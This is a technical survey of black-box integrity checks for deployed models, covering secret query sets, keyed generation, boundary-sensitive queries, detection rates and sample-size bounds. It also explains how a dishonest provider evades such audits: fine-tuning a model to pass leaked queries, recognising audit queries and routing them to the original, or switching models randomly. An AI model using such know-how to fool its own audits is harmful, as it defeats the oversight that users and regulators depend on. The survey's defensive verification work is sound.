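# Verifying a black-box model with secret queries: leaked keys and fine-tuning aimed at the query set

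## What a check with secret queries tests, and against whom

Black-box integrity verification tests whether a machine-learning model running on someone else's computers is still the one its owner or buyer agreed to. The person checking cannot inspect the model directly, so they send it inputs and compare its outputs with those recorded earlier from a trusted copy. They keep the inputs secret because a dishonest operator who knew them in advance could preserve the expected answers to them and change everything else.

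For example, a hospital might buy access to a regulator-approved image classifier that sorts chest X-rays. A company (the provider) runs the classifier on its own servers, takes in scans and returns a class such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". Later, the hospital or an auditor working for it (the verifier) wants to know whether the model now reading the scans (the deployed model) is still the approved one (the original model). The verifier has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the hardware or the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With label-only access, it sees only the top class and no probabilities. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) deliberately designed the checks in *TamperNN* for label-only access. A method that needs no probabilities works on more services, and services have good reason to withhold probabilities because attackers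 have used them to copy models.

The hospital has ordinary commercial reasons to ask. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes two risks for customers who upload a model to a cloud service. An intruder can alter the file in transit or in storage, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any input carrying a trigger of the intruder's choice. The cloud company can also swap in a compressed model to save money. The paper cites a compression of VGG-16, a well-known image network, that cut its storage 49-fold and its accuracy by 0.33%. At that rate, a hospital would see about one extra mistake in 300 scans, too few to notice. A hash of the model file, the usual test for tampering, does not help, because the provider computes the hash and can use an intact copy that it keeps but does not serve.

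It is hard to say how often this happens with medical classifiers. For language models, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers and found that 45.83% failed a test of model identity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers are grey-market sellers, not licensed device makers, and Zhang and colleagues add that such a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended.

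The check itself has five steps.

1. The verifier draws a secret key, a random value, and a query-making procedure turns it into a query set of perhaps ten images.
2. Someone with access to the original model runs the images through it and records the expected answers.
3. The verifier sends the images to the deployed model as if they were ordinary requests.
4. The verifier compares the answers with the recorded ones.
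5. A pass rule turns the comparison into accept or reject.

Le Merrer and Trédan use the strictest pass rule, which is to reject the model after a single mismatch. If the original model is deterministic, an honest provider always passes, because the original gives the same answers that were recorded.

Step 2 is awkward for a hospital, which has never held the original model. *Michscan* (2025), a paper on integrity checks through power consumption, notes that a buyer with only black-box access depends on the model's owner to make the test inputs. If the hospital instead records answers through the service on its first day, it can learn only whether the model has changed since then. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, object to making queries through a live service because the provider may already have tampered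 with the model. They would have the owner, or a delegate with full access to the original, make the queries, and a trusted third party store and distribute them. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, also rely on a trusted server. The hospital's seller and provider may be the same company, so somebody independent who holds the approved version, such as a test laboratory, has to record the answers.

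The approved version can also change lawfully. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, covers planned changes to AI-enabled products in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the National Law Review's summary, a manufacturer can file a description of planned modifications and have them authorised together with the device. A hospital needs separate expected answers for each authorised version, because it will reject an honest provider if it still compares against the first version after such an update.

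### Integrity and ownership

Much of the research on secret queries addresses a different problem. Researchers on both problems use the words "fingerprint" and "watermark", so it is easy to choose a method meant for the wrong one.

In ownership verification, the verifier is a developer who suspects that a rival's product is a stolen copy of their model. The thief has probably fine-tuned the copy (trained it further on new data) or pruned it (removed some of its weights), and either change may make the copy harder to identify. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) and *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both present methods designed to work against such a thief. The developer wants queries that the copy still answers the same way after fine-tuning, but that independently trained models answer differently.

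The hospital wants nearly the reverse. Its check is meant to detect whether someone has fine-tuned the classifier since its approval, so at least one answer should change if someone has. This requires queries with high sensitivity, which *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that an input's label changes when the model is modified, with the modification drawn from a stated distribution. An input may have high sensitivity to pruning and low sensitivity to a backdoor, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the modifications it covers are stated.

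Ownership checks and integrity checks need queries in different places. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, and fine-tuning shifts the boundaries between them. A small shift changes the class of an image close to a boundary but not of one deep inside a region, which is why some earlier ownership methods put their queries deep inside regions. Integrity methods put theirs near the boundaries. Bai, He and colleagues aim for points where several classes meet, and Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, aim for places where the boundary is steep. Geng and colleagues describe both kinds of query as extremely vulnerable to model modifications. That vulnerability is the hospital's reason to use them, but it is a defect for a developer chasing a thief, so Geng and colleagues redesign the queries to remove it.

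Ownership and integrity tests also have different pass rules. Geng and colleagues declare a model stolen when a large enough share of their fingerprints match, so they tolerate some mismatches. In watermarking, where a developer alters the model itself to carry a mark, the choice of mark also depends on the purpose. According to *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020), ownership calls for robust watermarks and integrity for fragile or reversible ones. If a hospital used an ownership test and got a match, it would learn that the deployed model descends from the approved one, but a fine-tuned or backdoored descendant would also match.

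### The check as a game

Nobody can judge what a pass shows without a definition of "still the same model". Cryptographers usually define such terms by writing the check as a game between the two parties.

The verifier draws a key k, derives the query set Q from it and records the answers of the original model f on Q. The provider holds f, knows how the procedure makes queries from a key, and has whatever else the game grants it. It submits a deployed model g. The verifier sends the queries in Q to g and applies the pass rule. The provider wins if the verifier accepts although g differs from f by more than a stated amount ε. A natural measure of the difference is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two models disagree:

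$$d(f,g)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)\neq g(x)]$$

where D is the distribution of inputs that matter, here the hospital's scans. Le Merrer and Trédan use the same quantity on a finite set, as the fraction of its inputs that get different labels. The check is sound against a given kind of provider if no provider of that kind wins with more than a small probability δ.

The game needs ε above zero because a model that departs from the original on one scan in a million will get past almost any short list of queries. With ε at zero, the provider would win nearly every time, and the game would be useless for comparing checks. Honest operation also varies a little. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) finds that honest language-model providers shift their outputs through undocumented settings such as default system prompts, so an auditor has to accept a range of legitimate configurations. Some work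 does use the stricter standard. Le Merrer and Trédan count two models as distinguishable if a single input separates them, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that a language-model provider's output distribution equals the specified one against the alternative that it differs for some prompt.

The verifier has to choose D as carefully as ε. Le Merrer and Trédan discuss a backdoored face-recognition model whose accuracy on the original test data had dropped by only 2.35%. It behaves much like the original on ordinary faces, so a tolerance of a few per cent might cover it, but anyone carrying the trigger can make it return the wrong person. A verifier who worries about backdoors has to define the difference over inputs that include triggers, even though the verifier does not know the trigger.

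Some disagreements may also deserve more weight than others. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a contest over single outputs, where the cheating party wins by convincing a client that the model returned something it did not. The paper leaves open how to measure the distance between outputs, so confusing two similar classes can count for less than confusing two very different ones. The hospital would surely want a missed tumour to count for more than a mix-up between two harmless shadows.

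Written this way, the game also shows a gap between the pass rule, which depends on the model's answers on Q, and the winning condition, which depends on its answers on D. A pass is evidence about how the model behaves on the hospital's scans only because most changes to a model that disturb its answers on D disturb its answers on Q even more. This is an empirical regularity about careless tampering, and a provider who knows Q can train the model to break it.

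### What the provider may know

A claim that a check "detects tampering" is therefore incomplete unless it states what the provider knows. At every level below, the provider has full access to the hosted model and can keep a copy of the original. With that copy, it can work out the expected answer to any query it obtains, so keeping the answers secret protects very little if the query images leak.

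- It knows the method only. It can make its own queries of the same kind, but not the verifier's. Hoque and colleagues start here, and also consider weaker providers who do not know which of several published methods the verifier uses.
- It knows some past queries. The threat model in the 2024 paper by Bai and colleagues allows for this, with queries coming from confederates. Where a third party distributes queries to customers, the provider can pose as a customer. It also needs no thief at all, since every check delivers its queries to the provider's own servers. To limit such replay, Wang and colleagues intend their queries to be used once per user and within a limited time, though that wording leaves room for the same query to reach the provider again from another customer.
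- It knows the whole query set before it has to answer. Wang and colleagues come close to this in a worst case where the adversary has collected a large number of queries with their labels. They treat separately the theft of the data behind their query generator.
- It knows the key. It can then reproduce every query that the key generates, including those the verifier has not sent yet.

Published tests cover the list unevenly. Hoque and colleagues assume that the verifier's storage is safe and exclude providers who break into it. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the query set is secret. They call this set the key and have no separate random value behind it. Neither paper's detection rates can therefore be used to judge how well a check works against a provider who has stolen the queries.

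### Altering the model and switching between models

So far the provider has submitted one model g, which answers everyone. To win, the provider must find a g that gives the expected answers on Q and differs from f elsewhere. Wang and colleagues mention this attack, in which the adversary trains the modified model to answer the verification queries correctly. The adversary must know the queries, or at least similar ones, before the training ends.

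A provider can also cheat without any such model by keeping the original running beside a cheaper or altered one and sending the original only the requests that look like a check. The verifier then receives genuine answers from a model that isn't used on patients' scans. Cai and colleagues describe this for benchmark questions, which a provider can spot by simple text matching. Text matching doesn't work on secret queries, but Hoque and colleagues show that queries from five published integrity methods share statistical traits that let a provider who knows the method recognise them on arrival, without having seen those particular queries before.

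Meta reportedly did much the same in a case outside machine learning. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report that the company tracked which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its advertisement library for scams, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. In the audit game that Godinot and colleagues base on this example, the provider falsifies answers without changing its model. In a fairness audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, it can hide an excess disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers.

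A provider can also switch between models without recognizing the verifier's queries. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that sends each request to the original model with probability p and to a substitute otherwise. If a query would expose the substitute with probability s, it exposes this provider with probability (1 − p)s. For example, if s is 0.5 and the substitute handles a fifth of the traffic, the probability drops to 0.1. The verifier can compensate by sending more queries, provided the mixing is random. *KBF* (2026), which estimates the substituted share for language models, warns that its estimates may not represent ordinary traffic if the routing depends on a request's content or on signs of an audit. Providers can also switch models over time. Zhang and colleagues note that an endpoint that passed during their measurements may behave differently later.

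The two kinds of cheating call for different defences. To catch an altered model, the verifier needs queries that the provider did not have when it trained the model. Those queries do not protect against switching if they don't look like scans, or if they all arrive in one batch from an account that the provider knows belongs to an auditor.

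## Making the query set from a secret key

An auditor working for the hospital could generate queries at random. If the random choices come from a key, anyone who holds the key can generate the same queries again, and nobody else can predict the choices.

### From a key to queries

The usual tool is a pseudorandom function, F, which takes a key and an input and returns a string of bits. The same key and input always give the same string, but someone without the key cannot tell the strings from random bits, even after seeing the strings for many other inputs. HMAC-SHA256, which is built from a hash function, is a common choice and returns 256 bits.

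The auditor numbers the queries and computes a seed for each one:

$$s_i=F_k(\text{model version}\,\|\,\text{check number}\,\|\,i)$$

Here i is a counter, and ‖ joins the parts into one input. Including the model version and the check number gives every check fresh seeds from the same key. A query-making procedure G then turns each seed into a query, and the original model f supplies the expected answer:

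$$x_i=G(f,P,s_i),\qquad y_i=f(x_i)$$

P is a pool of source inputs, such as a collection of chest X-rays. The seed can determine which X-ray to start from, what disturbance to add, or which classes to target. In schemes that train special answers into the model, the seed can also determine the expected label.

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, describe such a chain in full. They feed a master key and a model's identifier into HMAC-SHA256 to get a key for that model. This key seeds a generator that picks secret pixel positions. Most work on integrity queries uses ordinary randomness at these points, so a verifier who wants a keyed version has to add the seeds.

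The provider knows G and holds f, and it may well have P too. The key therefore hides only the choices that G leaves open, and there may be few of them. Suppose the auditor uses a 256-bit key to pick ten images from a public set of 1,000, and G turns each image into a query by a fixed recipe. The provider can compute all 1,000 possible queries and their expected answers, and a deployed model that keeps those answers will pass whichever of the roughly 2⁷⁸ possible query sets the key selects. If the model keeps those answers for only a fraction c of the pool, it still passes a check of m independently drawn queries with probability at least cᵐ. With c at 95% and ten queries, that is about 60%.

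The auditor needs a larger pool, a private pool, or a recipe with choices that are also set by the key. A longer key would not help here. A hospital is fairly well placed to build a private pool because it can use archived scans that it has never sent to the provider.

The guarantee of a pseudorandom function also covers only the seeds. A provider who learns ten seeds cannot compute the eleventh, but the eleventh query may still resemble the first ten, for example because it starts from a similar scan and ends near the same part of the boundary. A model trained to keep its answers to the first ten may then also keep its answer to the eleventh, and cryptography cannot prevent that.

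A poorly chosen seeding function can discard most of the key. NumPy's older one accepts only values below 2³², about 4.3 billion, which is few enough for a provider to search. Regenerating queries from the key can also be unreliable, because many procedures run hundreds of steps of numerical optimisation, and rounding differences between graphics processors can produce slightly different images. It is safer to save each query as the exact file the service will receive, and to record the original model's answer to it.

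### Ordinary inputs and sensitive samples

The simplest procedure returns the source image unchanged, so the key only selects scans from an archive. The auditor needs no access to the weights, and the queries look like normal traffic because they are unmodified scans. However, they are not very sensitive to changes in the model, because most scans lie far from any decision boundary.

He and colleagues proposed a more responsive query, the sensitive sample, in 2018. It is an ordinary image with small changes that make the model's outputs react as strongly as possible to changes in its weights. Write the outputs as f(W, x), where W is the set of weights the verifier cares about. If tampering changes W by Δw, the ideal query maximises the squared distance between f(W + Δw, x) and f(W, x). The verifier does not know Δw, but for a small change, output i moves by roughly its gradient with respect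 to the weights, multiplied by Δw. The method therefore drops Δw and maximises the total squared length of those gradients:

$$S(x)=\sum_i\left\|\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_2^2=\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2$$

The search starts from a natural image x₀ and changes it step by step to increase this function. Every pixel must stay in its valid range, and the result must stay within a small distance r of x₀ (‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r).

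Dropping Δw is justified on average if the change is equally likely to point in any direction, but a change the provider chooses deliberately may not meet that condition. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) also includes only the last layer's weights in W in its experiments, on the grounds that every existing attack modifies that layer.

One sensitive sample can still miss a change. If a neuron outputs zero for a given image, small changes to the weights connected to it don't affect the model's answer. He and colleagues therefore generate a bag of 500 samples and choose from it greedily, each time taking the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered. The greedy step always selects the same samples from the same bag, so in a keyed version the key has to determine what goes into the bag.

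He and colleagues tested the selected sensitive samples with label-only access. A single sample missed the change in 5.93% of checks on a face recogniser with a backdoor, 12.26% on a traffic-sign classifier altered to misread stop signs, and 48.93% on a compressed image classifier. Using eight samples cut the miss rate for the compressed model to 0.04%. Getting that model's miss rate down to 1% took eight sensitive samples or 126 ordinary validation images, which implies that each ordinary image had about a 3.6% chance of detecting the change. For the altered traffic-sign classifier, it took two sensitive samples or 83 ordinary images.

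Sensitive samples miss more model changes when the service returns only the top label. On the backdoored face recogniser, the miss rate for a single query fell from 5.93% to 0.00% when the service returned its top three labels, and to 0.21% when it returned probabilities rounded to one decimal place. This is because S(x) counts any change in the outputs. A query can score well because its leading probability drops from 95% to 70%, even though the top label stays the same.

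### Queries where several classes meet

Queries near a decision boundary work better when the verifier sees only labels. Bai and colleagues built their 2024 method, IBSF, around points where K classes have nearly equal probability. At K = 2, the query lies near the border between two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". At K = 10, ten classes are nearly tied for the highest probability. K cannot exceed the number of classes C, so a hospital with a two-class classifier can only use K = 2.

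To find such a point, IBSF takes a set T of K classes, by default those with the highest probabilities for the source image. It then adds a small disturbance that maximises the partial Shannon entropy of those classes:

$$H_T(x)=-\sum_{i\in T}y_i\log y_i,\qquad \|x-x_0\|_p\le r$$

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i. For K of three or more, the maximum is at 1/K for each class in T and zero for the rest. For K = 2 in a model with more classes, it falls at about 37% each, with the remaining 26% on other classes, but the two chosen classes still tie for the lead.

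Bai and colleagues support the method with a theorem that expected sensitivity rises with K. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after tampering, and assume that tampering moves each probability up as often as down. The expected sensitivity is then the entropy of the original probabilities, which is log K when K labels tie. This value doesn't depend on the size of the tampering, and an untouched model would get the same score. The theorem therefore ranks points only by how evenly the model spreads its probability across labels, and the experiments have to show that points with more even probabilities change label more often.

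A simple calculation helps explain why they should. Suppose that K classes tie almost exactly and that tampering shifts their scores at random, favouring none of them. Each class is then equally likely to score highest, so the original top class stays highest with probability 1/K and the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K. These probabilities can be compared with measured one-query detection rates on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, after gentle fine-tuning of only the last layer. SDBF is a 2025 refinement of IBSF.

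| K | 1 − 1/K | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56.3% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 75% | 68.9% | 83.2% |
| 6 | 83% | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 88% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 88.7% | 91.4% |

The match is close for such a crude model, but it does not hold for every kind of tampering. Against backdoors on ImageNet, IBSF reached 84.9% at K = 2, well above the calculated rate, probably because a larger change can bring classes from outside the tie to the top. Results were well below the calculated rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for attacks that make the model misclassify particular samples. Bai and colleagues measured 35.7% at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. Those attacks change the model very little, and since the ties are never exact, some queries presumably stayed on the same side of the boundary. The calculation suggests that most of the gain comes from the first ten tied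 classes, because going from ten to a hundred adds at most nine percentage points.

Bai and colleagues designed SDBF to combine boundary position with response to weight changes. It places queries where the boundary is steep, so that a small change to the model shifts the outputs substantially. Maximizing that response directly takes a lot of computation, because the sensitive-sample objective is itself a gradient and gradient ascent on it requires second derivatives. SDBF instead searches for boundary points with large, widely spread logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. This might work because each logit is a weighted sum of features from the layer below. Large features tend to produce large logits, and they also magnify the effect of any change in the weights.

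SDBF relies on steepness, but developers can deliberately smooth a model through adversarial training, which teaches it to keep its answer when someone slightly disturbs the input. On two large CIFAR-10 models trained that way, SDBF was slightly worse at detection at K = 2 and took slightly longer, but it stayed effective at higher K. A plausible reason is that adversarial training smooths borders between pairs of classes and does nothing specific to the places where three or more meet.

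For both methods, most of the secrecy comes from the source images. Given the same image, model and settings, IBSF's default recipe produces practically the same query every time. The key could also determine which classes tie, instead of always using the top K. On CIFAR-10 there are 210 ways to choose six of the ten classes but only one way to choose all ten, so the most sensitive setting, K = 10, removes that choice. Bai and colleagues recognise this trade-off and note that setting K below C, the number of classes, gives more variety. They also attribute IBSF's resistance when some queries leak to varied source images. SDBF includes a separate strategy for spreading queries over the boundary. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends the entropy idea to language models.

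### Boundary queries without the weights

IBSF, SDBF and sensitive samples all require the original model's weights, which a developer may refuse to share. Wang and colleagues designed PublicCheck for a verifier who can only run the original model and read its outputs. PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code z and a decoder De rebuilds the image from z. Small changes to z alter features of the image, such as its shape or texture, whereas IBSF alters individual pixels.

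PublicCheck first finds the smallest change to the code that gives the rebuilt image a different class:

$$\mu=\arg\min_{\Delta z}\|\Delta z\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(De(z+\Delta z))\neq f(De(z)),\;\|\Delta z\|\le\Delta_{\max}$$

It then draws random changes from a normal distribution centred on μ and rebuilds an image from each. These images lie on both sides of the boundary. A filter removes any that look too unlike reference images of the same class, and one of the remaining images becomes the query. The search finds μ without the weights by trying random variations and using the outputs to estimate which direction to move in. This usually takes at most 100 iterations. The main version uses class probabilities to make the queries, but checking the deployed model requires only labels.

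Wang and colleagues use a session key to decrypt a sample of training data held on the trusted server, rather than to generate the queries. To make the queries depend on a key, the verifier would have the seed determine the source images and the random changes.

Wang and colleagues describe the supply of queries as infinite because the random changes are continuous, but their experiments started from only about 20 reference images. The variations may cluster near about 20 places on the boundary, so a provider that has seen one query from each place might have little left to learn.

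With one query, PublicCheck detected backdoor attacks about 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 88% of the time on CIFAR-100. For compressed models, the rates were 57% and over 90%. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on CIFAR-100 to its larger number of classes, which gives a model more complicated decision boundaries. With five queries, PublicCheck detected every case they tried on their main datasets. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, however, it visibly distorted the area around a wolf's eye, whereas the changes made by IBSF and sensitive samples were almost imperceptible. A radiologist or a provider's software might notice a similar distortion in a scan.

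### Answers drawn from the key

A developer can also choose the expected answers in advance and train the model to give them, rather than taking them from the original model as in the methods so far. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, do this for integrity checks. They construct a set of trigger images from a user's secret key, then fine-tune an already trained model on normal images and trigger images, alternating between two stages, so that it learns the triggers and keeps its normal abilities. The result is meant to be fragile, so that the model's answers to the triggers become unstable if someone later fine-tunes it maliciously.

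Embedding the triggers changes the weights, so the developer must do it before the regulator approves the model, and a hospital cannot add them later. A hospital that did not want to share a secret with the provider's other customers would also need its own trigger set, or at least a separately marked model.

In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) use the secret key to generate the labels as well as the images. The images are synthetic, such as geometric patterns, and they draw each label uniformly at random from the C classes, regardless of what the image shows. The paper is about ownership of an unusual kind of model that represents each class by one very long vector, but the statistics apply to any classifier.

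If a model has no connection to the key, it matches each label with probability exactly 1/C, averaged over the random draw. This is true even if the model answers "class 3" to every strange input, because the key draws class 3 only one time in C. The number of matches M among n triggers then follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(M\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac1C\right)^j\left(1-\frac1C\right)^{n-j}$$

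With 50 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model gets at least 14 matches less than once in 1,000 trials. The threshold for the same rarity is eight matches with 26 classes and 18 with six. Poursiami and colleagues ran 36,000 trials per dataset with unmarked models and wrong keys, and the false alarm rates were close to these predictions. There is no such formula for recorded answers, because independently trained models can agree for other reasons. Two X-ray classifiers, for example, will agree on most ordinary scans because both are usually right.

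An integrity check can use labels drawn from the key, but it needs a stricter threshold than 14 matches out of 50, which a badly damaged copy could also reach. If every answer must match, an unrelated ten-class model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three queries. The chance could be much higher for a lightly modified copy of the original, which has already learned the labels and may still reproduce nearly all of them. Poursiami and colleagues found that the marks in their two better-performing model types survived continued training, so those triggers would be poor at detecting fine-tuning.

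Embedding the triggers lowered those two model types' accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points on average when the triggers were equivalent to about 1% of the training data. The simplest type did not learn the triggers at that level and matched between 3.0 and 7.7 of the 50, close to chance.

The hospital could also use another part of the ownership scheme, in which the owner publishes a timestamped hash of the key before deployment. The hash fixes the key without revealing it. An auditor who did the same could later reveal the key to a court or regulator and prove that it had not hand-picked the queries after seeing the provider's answers. The auditor would also have to fix the source pool and the query-making procedure in advance, since the same key selects different queries from a different pool.

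### A secret target in the output

Yao and Juarez, who called an earlier version of their method AuthPrint, keep secret which part of the output their verifier examines. The verifier sends no special inputs. The method is for image generators, whose output is large enough for a key to hide which part is checked. It would not help with a classifier that returns a single label.

The model's key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel image. The verifier collects images from the original generator and trains a neural network R, the reconstructor, to predict the values at those secret positions from the image as a whole. Different generators leave different regularities between pixels, so R predicts well on images from the original and worse on images from other generators. For a new image x and the set of secret positions S, the score is the average squared error:

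$$e(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\bigl(R_j(x)-x_j\bigr)^2$$

The verifier accepts the image if the score is below a threshold, which it sets using only genuine images. There are more than 2⁴⁴⁰ ways to choose the positions, so the key's length is the tighter limit here, unlike in the example with 1,000 public images.

Yao and Juarez tested the method on six versions of the same generator that differed only in the amount of training data and how it was processed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine images, the method accepted an average of 2.2% of images from the other five versions, and a few closely related pairs accounted for most of those errors. This is a good result for versions so alike, but an honest provider still fails on one image in 20, so a verifier cannot reject a provider after a single mismatch, as it can with a deterministic classifier. They did not test a provider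 that alters its images to pass the check.

In a separate test with 12 generators, attackers did doctor the images. They knew the method but had to guess the key, and they hid an image's true source only 0.54% of the time. Yao and Juarez also tried concealing 31 of the 63 frequency measurements in a public test. Attackers using only the visible measurements still hid the source in 76% of cases, and the test's ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 77%. Concealing part of a public test gave much less protection than using the key to define a new one.

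### Comparing the methods

The methods differ first in what the verifier must have. Bai and colleagues measured the times below for ResNet50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet.

| Method | Access to the original model | What a key can choose | Cost of making queries | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Top labels | Source images | One run of the model each | No |
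| Sensitive samples | Weights | Source images | 141 seconds each | No |
| IBSF | Weights | Source images, tied classes | 3.9 seconds each | No |
| SDBF | Weights | Source images, tied classes | Reported as lower than earlier methods | No |
| PublicCheck | Outputs, normally probabilities | Source images, random changes | 17 seconds each, plus training an autoencoder | No |
| Key-built triggers | Ability to train it | Images and labels | Further training of the model | Yes |
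| Secret pixel targets | Generated images | Pixel positions | Training one reconstructor per model | No |

Generation time will rarely determine the choice of method for ten queries, since even sensitive samples would take under half an hour. It matters more for a server that has to supply fresh queries to thousands of customers.

Sensitivity separates the methods more sharply. Bai and colleagues report that SDBF beats earlier label-only methods in both detection and efficiency. The ImageNet results show how often one query exposed each kind of change, with IBSF and SDBF at K = 10:

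| Change to the model | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | IBSF | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 35.4% | 42.5% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Unlearning (removing the effect of some training data) | 43.1% | 59.4% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Different architecture | 82.6% | 84.5% | 94.8% | 96.1% |

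The gap is widest for small changes to the model. Fine-tuning only the last layer at a very low learning rate leaves most labels unchanged, and sensitive samples detected it only about a third of the time, even though He and colleagues had optimised theirs for last-layer weights. This fits the earlier point that a query's outputs can change a lot without its label changing. Every method detects large changes more easily, but when the provider had substituted a model with a different architecture, a single SDBF query still got the expected answer about 4% of the time.

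Most of IBSF's advantage over PublicCheck seems to come from a larger K. IBSF detected last-layer fine-tuning 88.7% of the time at K = 10 but only 56.3% at K = 2, compared with 42.5% for PublicCheck. A hospital with a two-class model should therefore expect a detection rate closer to the two lower figures, whichever boundary method it uses.

The percentages may not carry over directly to another model. Largely the same research group developed IBSF and SDBF and ran the older methods for comparison. In the IBSF experiments, each detection rate came from 1,000 tests, but those covered only ten altered models per type of tampering, each tested with 100 random draws of queries. The tests therefore measure variation between queries much better than variation between providers. None of the datasets consisted of medical scans. In all these comparisons, the models were altered without taking the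 check into account.

If the developer will give the test laboratory the weights, the hospital's strongest choice is SDBF or IBSF at the highest K the classifier allows, with unseen scans from the hospital's own archive as source images. If the developer will provide only outputs, the laboratory can use PublicCheck, which is less sensitive. In both cases, the laboratory should try the finished queries on copies of the original model that it has altered itself, for example by light fine-tuning and by compression, to measure detection rates for the model the hospital actually uses. It should also run the unaltered original on several kinds of hardware, because rounding alone might change the label of a query balanced between ten classes, and the hospital would then accuse an honest provider.

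## How many queries to send, and what a pass shows

A test laboratory that has made its queries still has to decide how many to send. Suppose the deployed model gives a different answer from the original on a share ε of the inputs from which the laboratory draws. One random query misses the difference with probability 1 − ε, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below some small α, the laboratory needs

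$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

A simpler rule, n ≥ ln(1/α)/ε, always suffices, because −ln(1 − ε) is never smaller than ε.

With α at 1%, the exact expression gives 459 queries for ε = 1% and 4,603 for ε = 0.1%. Le Merrer and Trédan use the same formula but round down, so they give six queries for a change that flips half of all answers. Six queries leave a 1.6% chance of missing that change, which is above the 1% limit, so the laboratory needs seven.

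The formula also works in reverse. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, applies it to AI agents whose work a verifier re-runs. If all n answers match, the verifier can rule out, at level α, any ε above 1 − α^(1/n):

| Queries, all matching | Largest ε not ruled out at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 459 | 1.0% |
| 4,603 | 0.1% |

Ten matching answers on ordinary scans are weak evidence, because a model that disagrees with the original on a third of all scans would still match on all ten in about one check out of 60.

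α is the chance that a model this different would pass, not the chance that a model that passed is this different. The second chance depends on what the hospital believed before the test. If it thought nine providers in ten were serving a model with ε of 1%, a pass on 459 queries would lower that chance from 90% to about 8%. If it had thought one in ten were, a pass would lower the chance from 10% to about 0.1%.

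### What the bound assumes

**The provider chose the deployed model without knowing the queries.** The formula averages over random draws of queries against a model that is already settled. A provider who holds all 459 queries can serve a model that answers those correctly and everything else wrongly, and it will pass every time with ε close to 100%. The laboratory may draw the queries a year before the provider alters the model, provided they stay secret until the check. Once sent, they are no longer secret, so the next check needs new ones. (If only some queries leak, the others still count.)

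The model also has to stay the same. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists a constant likelihood of failure among the conditions for this kind of reasoning in safety engineering. A provider who swaps models the day after a check violates this condition. The laboratory can spread its queries over a month, but if a model with an ε of 1% serves only a fifth of that month's traffic, its effective ε is 0.2%, and the laboratory needs 2,301 queries instead of 459.

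**The queries are independent.** If the laboratory makes 459 queries from 20 scans, and all the variants of a scan give the same result, the 459 queries count as only 20. A model with ε of 1% has an 82% chance of passing all 20. Using several scans of the same patient causes a milder form of this problem.

Dependence between queries can also help detection if the verifier chooses them to complement each other. A single sensitive sample detected a compressed model about half the time, so two independent samples would detect it about 75% of the time. He et al. chose two samples to cover different neurons, and that pair detected it 84.7% of the time.

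**The provider cannot tell the queries from other traffic.** If it recognises a fraction d of them and answers those with the original model, the probability that a query exposes the change falls from s to (1 − d)s. It falls further if the most revealing queries are also the easiest to recognise.

Hoque and colleagues proved that queries' sensitivity to model changes makes them recognisable. Suppose that modifying the model changes the labels of a type of query more often than those of ordinary inputs, by a margin Δ. A provider can then run a privately altered copy beside the original and suspect every request on which the two disagree. The average of this test's accuracy on queries and its accuracy on ordinary requests is at least (1 + Δ)/2, which is 71.1% for SDBF, the steep-boundary method.

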